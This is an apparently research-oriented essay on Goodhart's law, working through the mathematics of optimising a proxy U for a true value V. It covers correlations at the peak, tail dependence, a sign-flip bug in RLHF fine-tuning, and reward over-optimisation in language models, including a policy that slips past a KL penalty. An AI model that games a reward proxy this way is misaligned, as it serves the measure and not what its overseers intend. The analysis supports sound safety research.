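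A search with an unrelated target is very unlikely to find the worst world by accident, because an optimiser needs as much information about V to minimise it as to maximise it. The danger comes mainly from systems that already contain a good description of V, where a very small error can lead to the worst world. *Formalizing the fragility of values* calls a misplaced minus sign "essentially a one-bit change" that produces the worst possible optimised outcome, but notes that small changes usually have small effects.

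In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue passages from books. They trained a reward model on human labellers' choices between possible continuations, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a KL penalty to keep the text close to ordinary language. In one experiment, they asked labellers to choose the most positive and happy continuation and to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative.

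While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still favoured natural language while rewarding negative sentiment. In terms of the Boltzmann tilt, training moved the model towards p(x) · exp(−bU(x)). The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished.

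Gibberish is the textual equivalent of randomly arranged matter. The bug produced text that was worse than gibberish by the labellers' standard, because everything except the sign still worked. "Maximally bad" is relative to that standard and to the limits set by the KL penalty. The damage was slight, since the output was only text and any reader could see that something was wrong. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting every labeller halt a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can. This works only if the system is still easy to stop once the fault is visible.

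Another precaution is to keep information about the worst worlds out of the system. Sotala and Gloor report a proposal by Yudkowsky that an AI should not contain a complete representation of human values, so that reversing its utility function would not make it aim for anything worse than death. In the plot model, a designer could replace V with U = max(V, 0), which gives a score of 0 to every world that is no better than an empty one. The best world is still the one with 1,000 happy lives. If the sign flips, all the worlds scoring 0 tie for first place, and a random choice among them has an average V of about −0.8 instead of −1,000. However, if the optimiser can't reach a good world, it has no reason to prefer an empty world to a miserable one, because both score 0.

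## How much of a correlation survives at the best outcome

An unrelated U has a correlation of 0 with V, and an exactly opposed one has a correlation of −1. A measure designed with V in mind usually has a correlation between 0 and +1. The simplest model of such a measure treats U and V as jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does every weighted sum of the two. This case is the most favourable to optimisation because the relation between U and V keeps the same form however high U goes.

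### V at U's peak

Measure both functions in standard deviations from their base averages, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is r, then

V = r · U + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is another standard normal variable, independent of U. Z stands for everything that affects V and that U misses.

Best-of-n selects by U alone, so Z still averages 0 in the chosen world. If m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, then

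E[V at U's peak] = r · m_n

There is no general formula for m_n in elementary terms, but it is easy to compute. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen methods and gets 3.85 for n = 10,000 by simulation.

| Worlds drawn (n) | Expected highest U (m_n) | Average V at U's peak, r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.38 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.26 | −0.50 |
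| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.47 | −0.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 4.38 | −0.97 |

If r is positive, the expected V of the chosen world keeps rising as the search widens, so there is no reversal. V follows the same bell curve as U, so the best of the n worlds by V also has an expected score of m_n. The world chosen for U therefore gains r · m_n over base on average, which is a share r of the gain from choosing for V. The regret is (1 − r) · m_n, so both the gain and the regret grow with n. If V averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and r is 0.5, searching a million worlds for the highest U finds one with a V of about 136 on average. Searching for the highest V would find one with a V of about 173.

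The gain rises slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of bits of optimisation, because m_n never exceeds √(2 ln n). Improving the measure can help far more than widening the search. At r = 0.9, a hundred draws give a V of 2.26, almost as much as a million draws at r = 0.5.

These are averages, and a single pick can fall below them. At r = 0.5, V has a standard deviation of 0.87 around its expected value once U is known. The best of ten worlds by U has about an 80% chance of being above average by V, and the best of a million has about a 99.7% chance.

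If U and V are negatively correlated, choosing the best world by U lowers the expected V as soon as there are two worlds to choose from. At r = −0.2, the loss is slight in a small search, but the best of a million worlds by U has an expected V almost a full standard deviation below the mean.

The Boltzmann tilt leads to the same conclusions. Tilting a jointly normal distribution with strength b raises average U by b and average V by r · b, so average V changes at a constant rate as b increases.

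The formula r · m_n relies on the normal model only for the assumption that the average V among worlds with a given U lies on a straight line, r · U. A correlation computed over all worlds does not guarantee this. In the earlier five-world example, where the correlation is 0.73, a straight line would predict that the world with the highest U has a V 1.03 standard deviations above average. Its V is only 0.36 above, because V peaks in the third world and then declines.

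### Regression to the mean

Only a share r of an extreme score on U is expected to carry over to V, an effect called regression to the mean. The same share applies at every level of U, so a world 1 standard deviation above average by U is expected to be r standard deviations above average by V, and a world 4 above is expected to be 4r above. The effect also holds from V to U, so the best world by V has an expected U of r · m_n.

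Gregory Lewis's essay *Why the tails come apart* made the idea familiar to people who compare charities and careers. The average NBA basketball player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. The fastest servers in tennis are very good players but not the best of their time. One possible explanation is that too much of a useful trait does harm, for instance if extra height eventually made a player less agile. Lewis thinks such hidden trade-offs are common, but the pattern is so widespread that he looks for an explanation that doesn't require them.

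His explanation starts from a scatter plot. The points for two correlated variables form a tilted ellipse, which gets narrower as the correlation gets stronger. Its ends are rounded, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest point. In the normal model, the ellipse is a line of equal probability density, and its equation is

u² − 2ruv + v² = (1 − r²) · c²

where c sets the size. The rightmost point is (c, rc) and the highest is (rc, c). They meet only if r = 1. The height of the rightmost point is r times the height of the top, which is the same share as in the table.

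Lewis also gives an argument based on the number of people at each level of intelligence. Suppose that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that these are independent and normally distributed. Of ten people who are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, none is likely to be 2 above average in conscientiousness. But a population with ten people at +4 in intelligence has around 500 at +3, and about 11 of those should exceed +2 in conscientiousness. Their totals of 5 or more beat the total of 4 that is typical of the +4 group. The richest person therefore probably comes from the +3 group, although the average person in the +4 group is richer.

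This second comparison matters most to someone who has to choose. Lewis concludes that the charity with the highest estimated value is probably not the best one but is still the best bet, since nobody knows which of the others is better. This conclusion agrees with the objector's in the siren-worlds exchange. The normal model also quantifies how good the bet is.

An R-square of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, so a score of +4 on one variable predicts a score of about +2.8 on the other. The essay mistakenly gives the prediction as +2, which would be right for a correlation of 0.5, or an R-square of 0.25.

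### How often the peaks coincide

The ellipse shows why the peaks tend to separate but not how often they do. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, give an exact formula. They were interested in weather, and asked how likely it is that two stations recorded their heaviest rainfall on the same day. A world is best by both functions if each of the other n − 1 worlds falls below it on both. If F(u, v) is the probability that a random world scores below u on U and below v on V, then

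P(the peaks coincide) = n · E[F(U, V)^(n−1)]

For independent functions, this reduces to the 1/n of the siren-worlds model. The probability depends only on how the two functions rank the worlds.

With two normal draws, the formula gives 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is two-thirds for r = 0.5. For the same correlation and larger samples, the results are approximately:

| Worlds drawn | Chance that the peaks coincide | Chance if r were 0 | Average share of the other worlds that beat U's peak on V | Average V at U's peak |
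|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 11% | 1% | 17% | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.01% | 7% | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 0.0001% | 3% | 2.43 |

Choosing the best world for U can therefore raise V a lot even when a different world is best for V. With a million worlds, the odds are about 250 to 1 that some other world is better by V than the one chosen for U. On average, about 34,000 are better, so the chosen world beats about 97% of the million. Its V is 2.43 standard deviations above the base average. As n grows, the number of better worlds rises while their share of the total falls.

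The share in the fourth column comes from where the top world by U ranks by V. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977) worked out the distribution of this rank for small samples in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant* and tabulated it for the normal case. They found that the large-sample approximation to the average rank needs only small corrections, even in modest samples.

A few unlucky picks rank very low, so the average rank is worse than the typical one. At r = 0.5 and n = 1,000,000, an average of 34,000 worlds rank above the pick, but only about 7,500 rank above the median pick.

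Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that jointly normal variables are, in the words of *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014), "asymptotically independent as soon as the correlation is less than unity". In a large enough sample, the highest U and the highest V behave as if they came from unrelated draws. Dombry and colleagues prove that the probability that the same outcome has both the highest U and the highest V tends to zero exactly when the two maxima become independent in this way. For jointly normal U and V, this happens even at a correlation of 0.9999.

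How quickly it tends to zero is a separate matter. Let t be the score that one world in n exceeds on average. For a normal variable, ignoring slowly changing factors, 1/n is about exp(−t²/2). The joint density at the point where both scores equal t is proportional to exp(−t²/(1 + r)), which is n^(−2/(1+r)). Multiplying by the n worlds that might occupy this corner gives

P(the peaks coincide) ≈ n^(−(1−r)/(1+r)), up to logarithmic factors

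Two lines of research confirm the rate. Anthony Ledford and Jonathan Tawn derived the joint tail of the normal distribution in 1996. Their formula, restated in *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* (2018), contains the same power of n and a factor of (log n)^(−r/(1+r)). The second line of research is on records. Each world in a sample is equally likely to be the best on both functions, so the chance of coincidence is n times the chance that the last world drawn beats all earlier ones on both. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (Hwang and Tsai, 2010) reports Alexander Gnedin's result for the last world's chance, which is a power of n times a power of log n. With two variables, setting Gnedin's main exponent to 2/(1 + r) makes the logarithmic factors agree as well.

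The power depends strongly on r. Leaving the logarithm aside:

- at r = 0, the exponent is −1, and doubling n halves the chance of coincidence;
- at r = 0.5, it is −1/3, and halving the chance takes eight times as many worlds;
- at r = 0.9, it is −1/19, and halving the chance takes about 524,000 times as many;
- at r = −0.2, it is −1.5, and the chance falls faster than it would for unrelated functions.

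For any positive correlation r, the probability that the same one of n worlds is best by both utility functions becomes arbitrarily large relative to 1/n as n grows. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* and *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* both state that this probability approaches 1/n, but asymptotic independence implies only that it goes to zero, not that it does so as fast as 1/n. The simulations on the first of these pages show the difference. For a correlation of 0.25, they put the chance of coincidence at 58% with two worlds, 17.9% with ten and 11.1% with twenty, which is about 1.2, 1.8 and 2.2 times 1/n.

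The same page reports that an even chance of one world being best on both functions takes a correlation of 0.78 for ten worlds, 0.91 for a hundred and 0.92 for 193. With any fixed correlation below one, that chance falls towards zero as the number of worlds grows, but it need not if the correlation rises too. Hüsler and Reiss showed in 1989 that normal maxima can stay dependent if the correlation approaches one at a suitable rate as the sample grows, according to *Maxima of A Triangular Array of Multivariate Gaussian Sequence* (Hashorva, Peng and Weng, 2014). For a correlation r and n worlds, the gap 1 − r has to shrink about as fast as 1/log n. Extrapolating from the simulated values suggests that an even chance with a million worlds would take a correlation of about 0.97.

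Separate peaks therefore don't show that U has little to do with V. Checking whether the peaks coincide is also an all-or-nothing test, because the best world by U fails it whether that world ranks second or last by V.

### When extremes occur together

Tail dependence measures whether two variables tend to be extreme at the same time. *Modeling short-ranged dependence in block extrema with application to polar temperature data* (2020) gives the usual definition. In terms of U and V, take the probability that a world is in the top fraction q by V, given that it is in the top fraction q by U. The tail dependence coefficient, χ, is the limit of this probability as q shrinks to zero:

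χ = lim (q → 0) P(V in its top q | U in its top q)

If χ is positive, the variables are asymptotically dependent. For jointly normal variables with r below one, χ is zero, but the conditional probability can approach zero slowly. At r = 0.5, a world in the top tenth by U has about a 32% chance of being in the top tenth by V. The chance is 13% for the top hundredth and 2.3% for the top ten-thousandth. Independence would give 10%, 1% and 0.01%. *A new representation for multivariate tail probabilities* (2013) notes that variables can be markedly dependent at every observable level and still be asymptotically independent.

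χ is zero for every normal pair that isn't perfectly correlated, so it can't be used to distinguish a good measure from a poor one. Ledford and Tawn introduced a second coefficient for this purpose. *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014) gives its value for the normal distribution as (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5 for unrelated functions, 0.75 at r = 0.5 and 0.95 at r = 0.9. Its reciprocal is the exponent 2/(1 + r) in the joint tail above.

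Extremes do occur together when both functions depend on a shared cause that is itself heavy-tailed. Suppose that

U = S + X and V = S + Y

where S, X and Y are independent and follow the same power law, shifted to an average of zero and with a finite variance. The correlation is 0.5, as in the normal example. Under a power law, however, an extreme total almost always comes from one enormous component, not from two fairly large ones. A very high U is equally likely to come from S or from X. If it comes from S, V is very high too, so χ is 1/2.

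The peaks coincide when the largest S in the sample exceeds both the largest X and the largest Y. These three maxima have the same distribution, so in a large sample this happens with probability 1/3. This agrees with the general theorem of Dombry and colleagues, in which the limiting probability is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, of the two limiting maxima. With a million worlds and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the peaks coincide is about 1/3 here and about 0.4% in the normal model.

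Heavy tails alone don't have this effect. *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* points out that two independent power-law variables have no tail dependence. The essay proposes that a link can arise from a common cause, as in the model above, or from a cascade in which one success makes the next more likely. For example, Arnold Schwarzenegger's bodybuilding titles led to celebrity, then film roles and eventually the governorship of California. The essay also estimates that about fifty people are elite in two fields, when independence would predict one, but this is much weaker evidence because, as the essay acknowledges, the fields were chosen after the fact.

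The essay goes too far in calling heavy tails necessary. Replacing each score by its rank, or mapping the scores in order onto a bell curve, removes the heavy tails without moving either peak or changing χ. Something pushing both functions to their extremes in the same worlds is what matters.

A shared source of extreme values can make χ positive without producing any correlation. Multiplying two standard normal variables by the same heavy-tailed random factor can give a pair that follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the original correlation is 0.5, χ is about 0.31. If it is zero, the new variables are also uncorrelated, but χ is still about 0.12 because a large factor can make both scores extreme at once. In that case the scores are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so the average V at U's peak is still zero.

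In the additive model, S and X contribute equally to U, so the expected V of a world with a given U is U/2. The world at U's peak therefore achieves half of the best available V on average, exactly as in the normal model with r = 0.5. But the spread around that average is very different. In the normal model with a million worlds, V at U's peak usually lies within about a standard deviation of 2.43. In the heavy-tailed additive model, the world at U's peak is about equally likely to be outstanding or quite ordinary by V.

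## When more optimisation turns a positive correlation negative

If U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, searching harder for high U always raises the expected V. This isn't guaranteed in most other models. The correlation is calculated over the base distribution, but optimisation shifts probability towards worlds that are rare in that distribution, and in those worlds a high U may go with a low V.

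### The covariance identity

Under the Boltzmann tilt, as noted for the five-world example, average V changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V. The proof is short. Let Z(b) be the sum of p(x) · exp(bU(x)) over all worlds. The expected V at strength b is

E_b[V] = Σ_x p(x) · exp(bU(x)) · V(x) / Z(b)

Differentiating exp(bU(x)) with respect to b brings down a factor of U(x), both in the numerator and in Z(b). The quotient rule then gives

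dE_b[V]/db = E_b[U · V] − E_b[U] · E_b[V] = Cov_b(U, V)

The subscript means that the averages use the tilted distribution. Expected V rises as long as U and V have a positive covariance among the worlds that the search now favours, and it starts to fall when this covariance turns negative. The correlation under the base distribution gives only the sign of the covariance at b = 0.

Other search methods follow a similar rule. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the score function, which is the rate at which each world's log-probability grows as pressure increases. Expected V changes at a rate equal to the covariance of V with this function. For the tilt, the score function is U minus its current average. For best-of-n, it is the logarithm of the world's percentile rank by U, plus a constant.

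### Three worlds with a correlation of 0.98

Suppose there are only three worlds:

| World | U | V | Base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.499 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 0.001 |

The correlation is 0.98, yet C is the best world by U and the worst by V. The tilt has these effects:

| Strength b | Probability of C | Covariance of U and V | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
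| 2 | 1.3% | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3.7% | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 10% | −0.16 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 45% | −0.49 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 86% | −0.25 | −0.71 |

At first the tilt mostly moves probability from A to B, which raises average V. But the odds of C against B, which start at 1 to 499, grow by a factor of about 2.7 with every unit of b. Average V starts to fall at b ≈ 2.7, and beyond b ≈ 5.1 it is lower than for a random draw.

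Data from the base distribution would probably not reveal the reversal. A random sample of 100 worlds has a 90% chance of not containing C, and the measured correlation is then 1 because U equals V in both of the other worlds.

Best-of-n does better than the tilt here if it stops early. Its average V reaches 0.98 at n = 8, when the search has almost certainly found B but probably not C. From n = 289 onwards, its average V is below the base average.

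*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, which it calls Goldilocks' law. Some U lets an agent with sufficiently limited abilities improve on the present level of V, however few bits of information about V a designer can convey. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises U brings about a catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomical.

Expected V can rise again after a reversal. Suppose we add a fourth world with a U of 3, a V of 2 and a probability of one in a billion. Expected V still rises to 0.88 and then falls to about −0.90 near b = 10, but then it climbs towards 2. This example contradicts a theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues, that expected V has at most one turning point for any bounded V. For the tilt and best-of-n, the claim holds if V changes direction only once as U increases.

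### Errors unrelated to V

In the three-world example, the whole difference between U and V is an error of 3 in the worst world. El-Mhamdi and Hoang start from a less hostile assumption. They write

U = V + X

where X is an error independent of V, and keep only the top fraction of worlds by U. Then they ask what correlation between U and V remains among the worlds kept. If it falls to zero, they speak of a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless. If it turns negative, they call the law strong and further optimisation harmful.

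Under the tilt, an independent error can't cause a reversal. Since exp(bU) = exp(bV) · exp(bX), a tilt towards U changes the distribution of V exactly as a tilt towards V would. V and X stay independent, so the covariance of U and V equals the variance of V, which is never negative. However, the tilt exists only if exp(bX) has a finite average, and for a power-law error that average is infinite at every positive b.

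If we keep only the worlds where U is above a threshold, raising the threshold slightly removes the worlds just above it. Average V then rises if the removed worlds are worse by V, on average, than those that remain, and falls if they are better. This holds for any error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that whether average V rises or falls depends on the tail of the error.

With normal errors and a normal V, the correlation among the top worlds tends to zero very slowly as selection gets stricter. If it is 0.9 overall, it is still 0.54 in the top 1% and 0.36 in the top millionth. Expected V keeps rising. The correlation falls only because the selected worlds have nearly the same U, so differences in U explain less of the variation in V.

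With exponential errors and a V spread evenly between 0 and 1, optimisation stops raising the average V at a definite point. If the errors average 0.1, the average V is 0.90 in the top 10% of worlds and stays at 0.90 under any stricter selection. This is because an exponential error is "memoryless", meaning that its expected excess over any level is the same however high the level. Raising the threshold further therefore removes the same proportion of good and bad worlds, and the correlation among those that remain is exactly zero.

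Power-law errors do cause a reversal. If V is the same as before and the error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³ for every x above 0.1, the overall correlation is 0.96.

| Worlds kept | Threshold on U | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0.50 |
| Top 55% | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Top 8% | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Top 0.007% | 3 | 0.60 |
| Top 0.00009% | 11 | 0.52 |

For any threshold m above 1.1, the average V is m/(2m − 1), which approaches 0.5 as m grows, so expected V rises and then falls back to the base average. At a threshold of 1.5, a world with a V of 1 needs an error of only 0.5 to pass, while one with a V of 0 needs 1.5, so the better world is 27 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 11, they need errors of 10 and 11, so the better world is only 1.33 times as likely to pass and V has little effect on which worlds the search selects.

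At these high thresholds, U and V are negatively correlated among the selected worlds. A world with a lower V needs a larger error to pass, and the larger the error a world needs, the further a power-law error exceeds that minimum on average. Among worlds that pass a threshold of 3, average U is 4.5 for those with a V of 0 and 4 for those with a V of 1. Within this group, a higher U therefore suggests a lower V, but the group's average V is still higher than that of worlds drawn at random.

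The average V of the worlds that pass a threshold on U can't fall below the base average as long as the error is independent of V. A world with a higher V needs a smaller error to reach any given U, so it is always at least as likely to pass. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n and to any other method that favours higher U. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe over-optimisation in this case as harmful. It is worse than stopping at the right moment, but on average no worse than not optimising at all.

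Their advice on when to stop is less reliable. They suggest keeping at least a fraction of worlds equal to the ratio of the error's standard deviation to V's, which they calculate as 30% in the example. But average V keeps rising until only the top 8% of worlds are kept. The discrepancy arises because their calculation takes the variance of a uniform V to be 1, when it is 1/12.

V may have a power-law tail too. If its tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation among the top worlds approaches 1, because an enormous U then almost always comes from an enormous V. If the error has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula implies that the correlation turns negative only if the exponents of the two power laws differ by more than one. They conclude that it turns negative however small the difference, but when the difference is less than one, a constant they take to be positive is negative.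 The rare worlds with an enormous V are then still common enough to raise the average V without limit.

### What "catastrophic" means

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use the same equation in *Catastrophic Goodhart* to study language models trained on human ratings. They prove that if the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, expected V returns to its average without optimisation as the threshold on U rises. They call this outcome catastrophic, although it is no worse than not optimising. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail, expected V grows without limit, provided V has no upper limit.

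El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the case of a bounded V with log-normal errors. Their numerical results suggested that expected V rises, falls and then rises again, though they warned that the computation might be unreliable. Log-normal errors meet the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' theorem, so expected V must eventually return to the base average, even if it rises a second time.

Both results assume that errors can be arbitrarily large. If there is a largest possible error and it can occur with any value of V, the world with the highest U has both the largest error and the highest V. The peaks then coincide, so an exhaustive search for the highest U would also find the highest V. In practice, that world may be too rare for any search to reach.

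Kwa and colleagues are mainly concerned that, when U has a heavy tail, the KL penalty may fail to prevent optimisation that raises U without raising V. Suppose that one world in t³ has a U above t. A model could follow its base distribution most of the time and pick a world with a U above t with probability 10/t. This raises average U by more than 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.15 if t is 1,000 and 0.0003 if t is a million. The model's behaviour barely changes, and if V has a light tail, average V barely changes either. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training need not find such a policy, but the penalty does little to discourage it.

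Other writers use the same words for different outcomes:

| Term | Used by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Goodhart | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | The correlation among the selected worlds falls to zero |
| Weak Goodhart | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Expected V stays below its maximum |
| Strong Goodhart | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | The correlation among the selected worlds turns negative |
| Strong Goodhart | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Expected V falls to its minimum |
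| Catastrophic | Kwa and colleagues | Expected V returns to its base average |
| Catastrophic | Cross and colleagues | Expected V falls to its minimum, for every optimiser and base distribution |

The power-law example is therefore strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one. It is catastrophic by Kwa and colleagues' definition but not by Cross and colleagues', which requires V to fall to 0.

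### Errors that are largest where V is worst

Optimisation can push V below the base average only if bad worlds reach a high U more often than good ones do. Bad worlds need larger errors to get there, so large positive errors must be more common where V is low.

Dependence between V and the error is not enough by itself to cause a reversal. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow the two to be correlated but assume they are jointly normal. Expected V still grows without limit as optimisation increases, as long as V varies more than the error does.

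It is also not enough for the errors to average zero. Kwa and colleagues describe a standard normal V with a normal error of variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of V and has a light tail, but almost all worlds with a very high U have an error, and V in those worlds cannot exceed 1. They give the limit of expected V as 0, but it is 1, because among the worlds with errors, those with V near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given U.

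Moving these errors to the worlds with a V below −1 has a much worse effect. The overall correlation is still 0.78, and selection by U gives approximately these results:

| Worlds kept | Average V |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Top 3% | 1.5 |
| Top 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Top 0.06% | −1.0 |

V ends up one standard deviation below the base average, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. Optimisation can therefore do harm without heavy-tailed errors, just because the scores of bad worlds are less accurate than those of good ones.

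El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the harm has no limit. V has a maximum of 0 and no minimum, and very bad worlds are exponentially rare. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail gets heavier as V gets worse. If the error's variance is 1% of V's, U and V have a correlation of 0.995, the same as with an independent error of that size. But expected V falls without limit as the threshold on U rises, because the highest U scores come from the worlds with the heaviest error tails.

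Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which V can't be negative and errors tend to be large when V is close to 0. As selection becomes stricter, expected V eventually falls to 0, and it falls *faster* if the errors have a lighter tail. The harm from optimisation therefore doesn't depend only on the tail of the error. The fall can also start very late. In one version of the model, V averages 1, the error averages 0.13, and the correlation exceeds 0.998. Expected V then keeps rising until the selection keeps fewer than one world in ten million.

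Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors of real reward models depend on V. They found that the scores two such models gave to tens of thousands of texts, including random strings and a chatbot's output, were mostly consistent with light tails. Light-tailed errors that are independent of V should not cause a reversal, yet Gao and colleagues had observed one when optimising against small reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in accuracy when best-of-n selects answers to mathematics problems. Dependence between the error and V would explain a reversal despite light tails, though Kwa and colleagues say Gao's reward models may instead have had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they tested.

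### How optimisation makes errors worse

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four types of Goodhart's law by the mechanism that separates U from V. In their simple case, the regressional type, U is V plus independent noise, and that noise alone can't push V below the base average.

In the extremal type, selection reaches worlds where the usual relation between U and V no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional cases to interpolating within a range of data and extremal cases to extrapolating beyond it. For example, height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record, who was 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The relation can fail because someone fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases, or because different forces operate at the extremes. Wind speed increases with altitude, but the pattern changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

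In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the policy that exploited the proxy made cars stop indefinitely on on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so it contributes almost nothing to a correlation measured on human driving, just as world C contributes little to the correlation of 0.98.

A limit on what is possible can have a similar effect. Suppose U and V are jointly normal, except that no world can have U² + V² above 16. The highest possible U is then 4, which requires V to be 0. If the correlation is positive, a moderate search for high U improves V, but an exhaustive search brings V back to its average.

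The causal type arises when someone acts on U or its causes instead of selecting among existing worlds. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. Building many windmills in a windy place may slow the wind that made the place attractive. The covariance identity does not cover this case, because it describes how probability shifts among worlds whose base probabilities are known, and the intervention changes those probabilities.

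In the adversarial type, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a story, which they say may be a legend, about a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. An agent can also act before the selection by making the worlds it prefers have a high U, as the imagined designer of siren worlds does. Large errors then occur in the worlds the agent prefers, and if its interests oppose V, those worlds have a low V.

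*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticises the classification, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful and that the regressional type doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The types also overlap, since an adversary may produce extremal or causal failures.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system that combines several of these mechanisms. The system recommends content, represented by a number, and the user answers whether the next item should be higher or lower. The user has a fixed underlying taste, but each recommendation pulls their current preference towards what the system has already shown. One setting controls how far the system moves after each answer. Both U and V score the match between content and current preference over 100 rounds, but U underestimates how strongly past recommendations influence the user.

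Across 100,000 random settings, U and V had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting by V had a V of 56,539, but the best setting by U had a V of only 986, so choosing by U lost more than 98% of the attainable V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems. We can also calculate only the regret from these two scores, and we would need the average V across all the settings to tell whether the chosen setting was worse than a random one.

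## Competition and cooperation over shared resources

Optimising U can reduce V even when U contains no error. Suppose U counts one kind of good, V counts another, and both counts are exact. If the two goods need the same resources, the world with the most of one may have none of the other, even though worlds with more of one usually have more of the other.

### Rich worlds have more of both

Let a world have resources R. It spends a share s on what U counts and the rest on what V counts:

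U = R · s and V = R · (1 − s)

Suppose R averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5, while s is independent of R and averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both functions then average 5, and their covariance is

Cov(U, V) = Var(R) · E[s] · (1 − E[s]) − E[R²] · Var(s) = 25 · 0.25 − 125 · 0.01 = 5

Each function has a variance of 7.5, so the correlation is 5/7.5, or about 0.67. It is positive because worlds differ more in how many resources they have than in how they divide them. If the standard deviation of s were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the correlation would be −0.29. At U's peak, however, the world has as many resources as possible and uses them all for U, so s = 1 and V is zero, compared with its average of 5.

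The biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong described this pattern in 1986, in a model where two traits share a single pool of resources. Energy that an animal spends on eggs can't also go into body fat, yet well-fed animals may have more of both than hungry ones. Differences in how much food animals get can therefore hide the trade-off from anyone who looks only at the correlation.

To see how V changes as the search gets stronger, suppose R is 5 or 15 with equal chances, and s is 0.5 in 96% of worlds, 0 in 2% and 1 in 2%. These numbers give the averages and standard deviations above. Best-of-n then has these results:

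| Worlds drawn (n) | Average V of the pick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 6.03 |
| 6 | 6.97 |
| 10 | 6.78 |
| 41 | 4.97 |
| 100 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 |

A small search for high U mostly finds a rich world where resources are divided evenly, which is good for V. A larger search finds a rich world where no resources go to V. If an agent can change the split but not the total, R, then V doesn't improve even at first. Because V = R − U, every gain in U is an equal loss in V, whatever the correlation across worlds.

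### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a more general version of this competition. A person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. In the terms used here, the person's utility function is V and the robot's objective is U. The model makes four assumptions:

- V is continuous and rises with every attribute.
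- A world is feasible only if its total cost stays within a limit. The cost is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- U is continuous, rises with each attribute it mentions and ignores the others. The robot keeps changing the world until U reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, its highest feasible value.

If this process settles on a world, every attribute that U omits is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that U includes, and get a higher score.

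The paper's example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so that V is 16, and the system then maximises only revenue and engagement quality. If it shifts resources evenly, V first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four scores are 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0, and V has fallen to 14.1.

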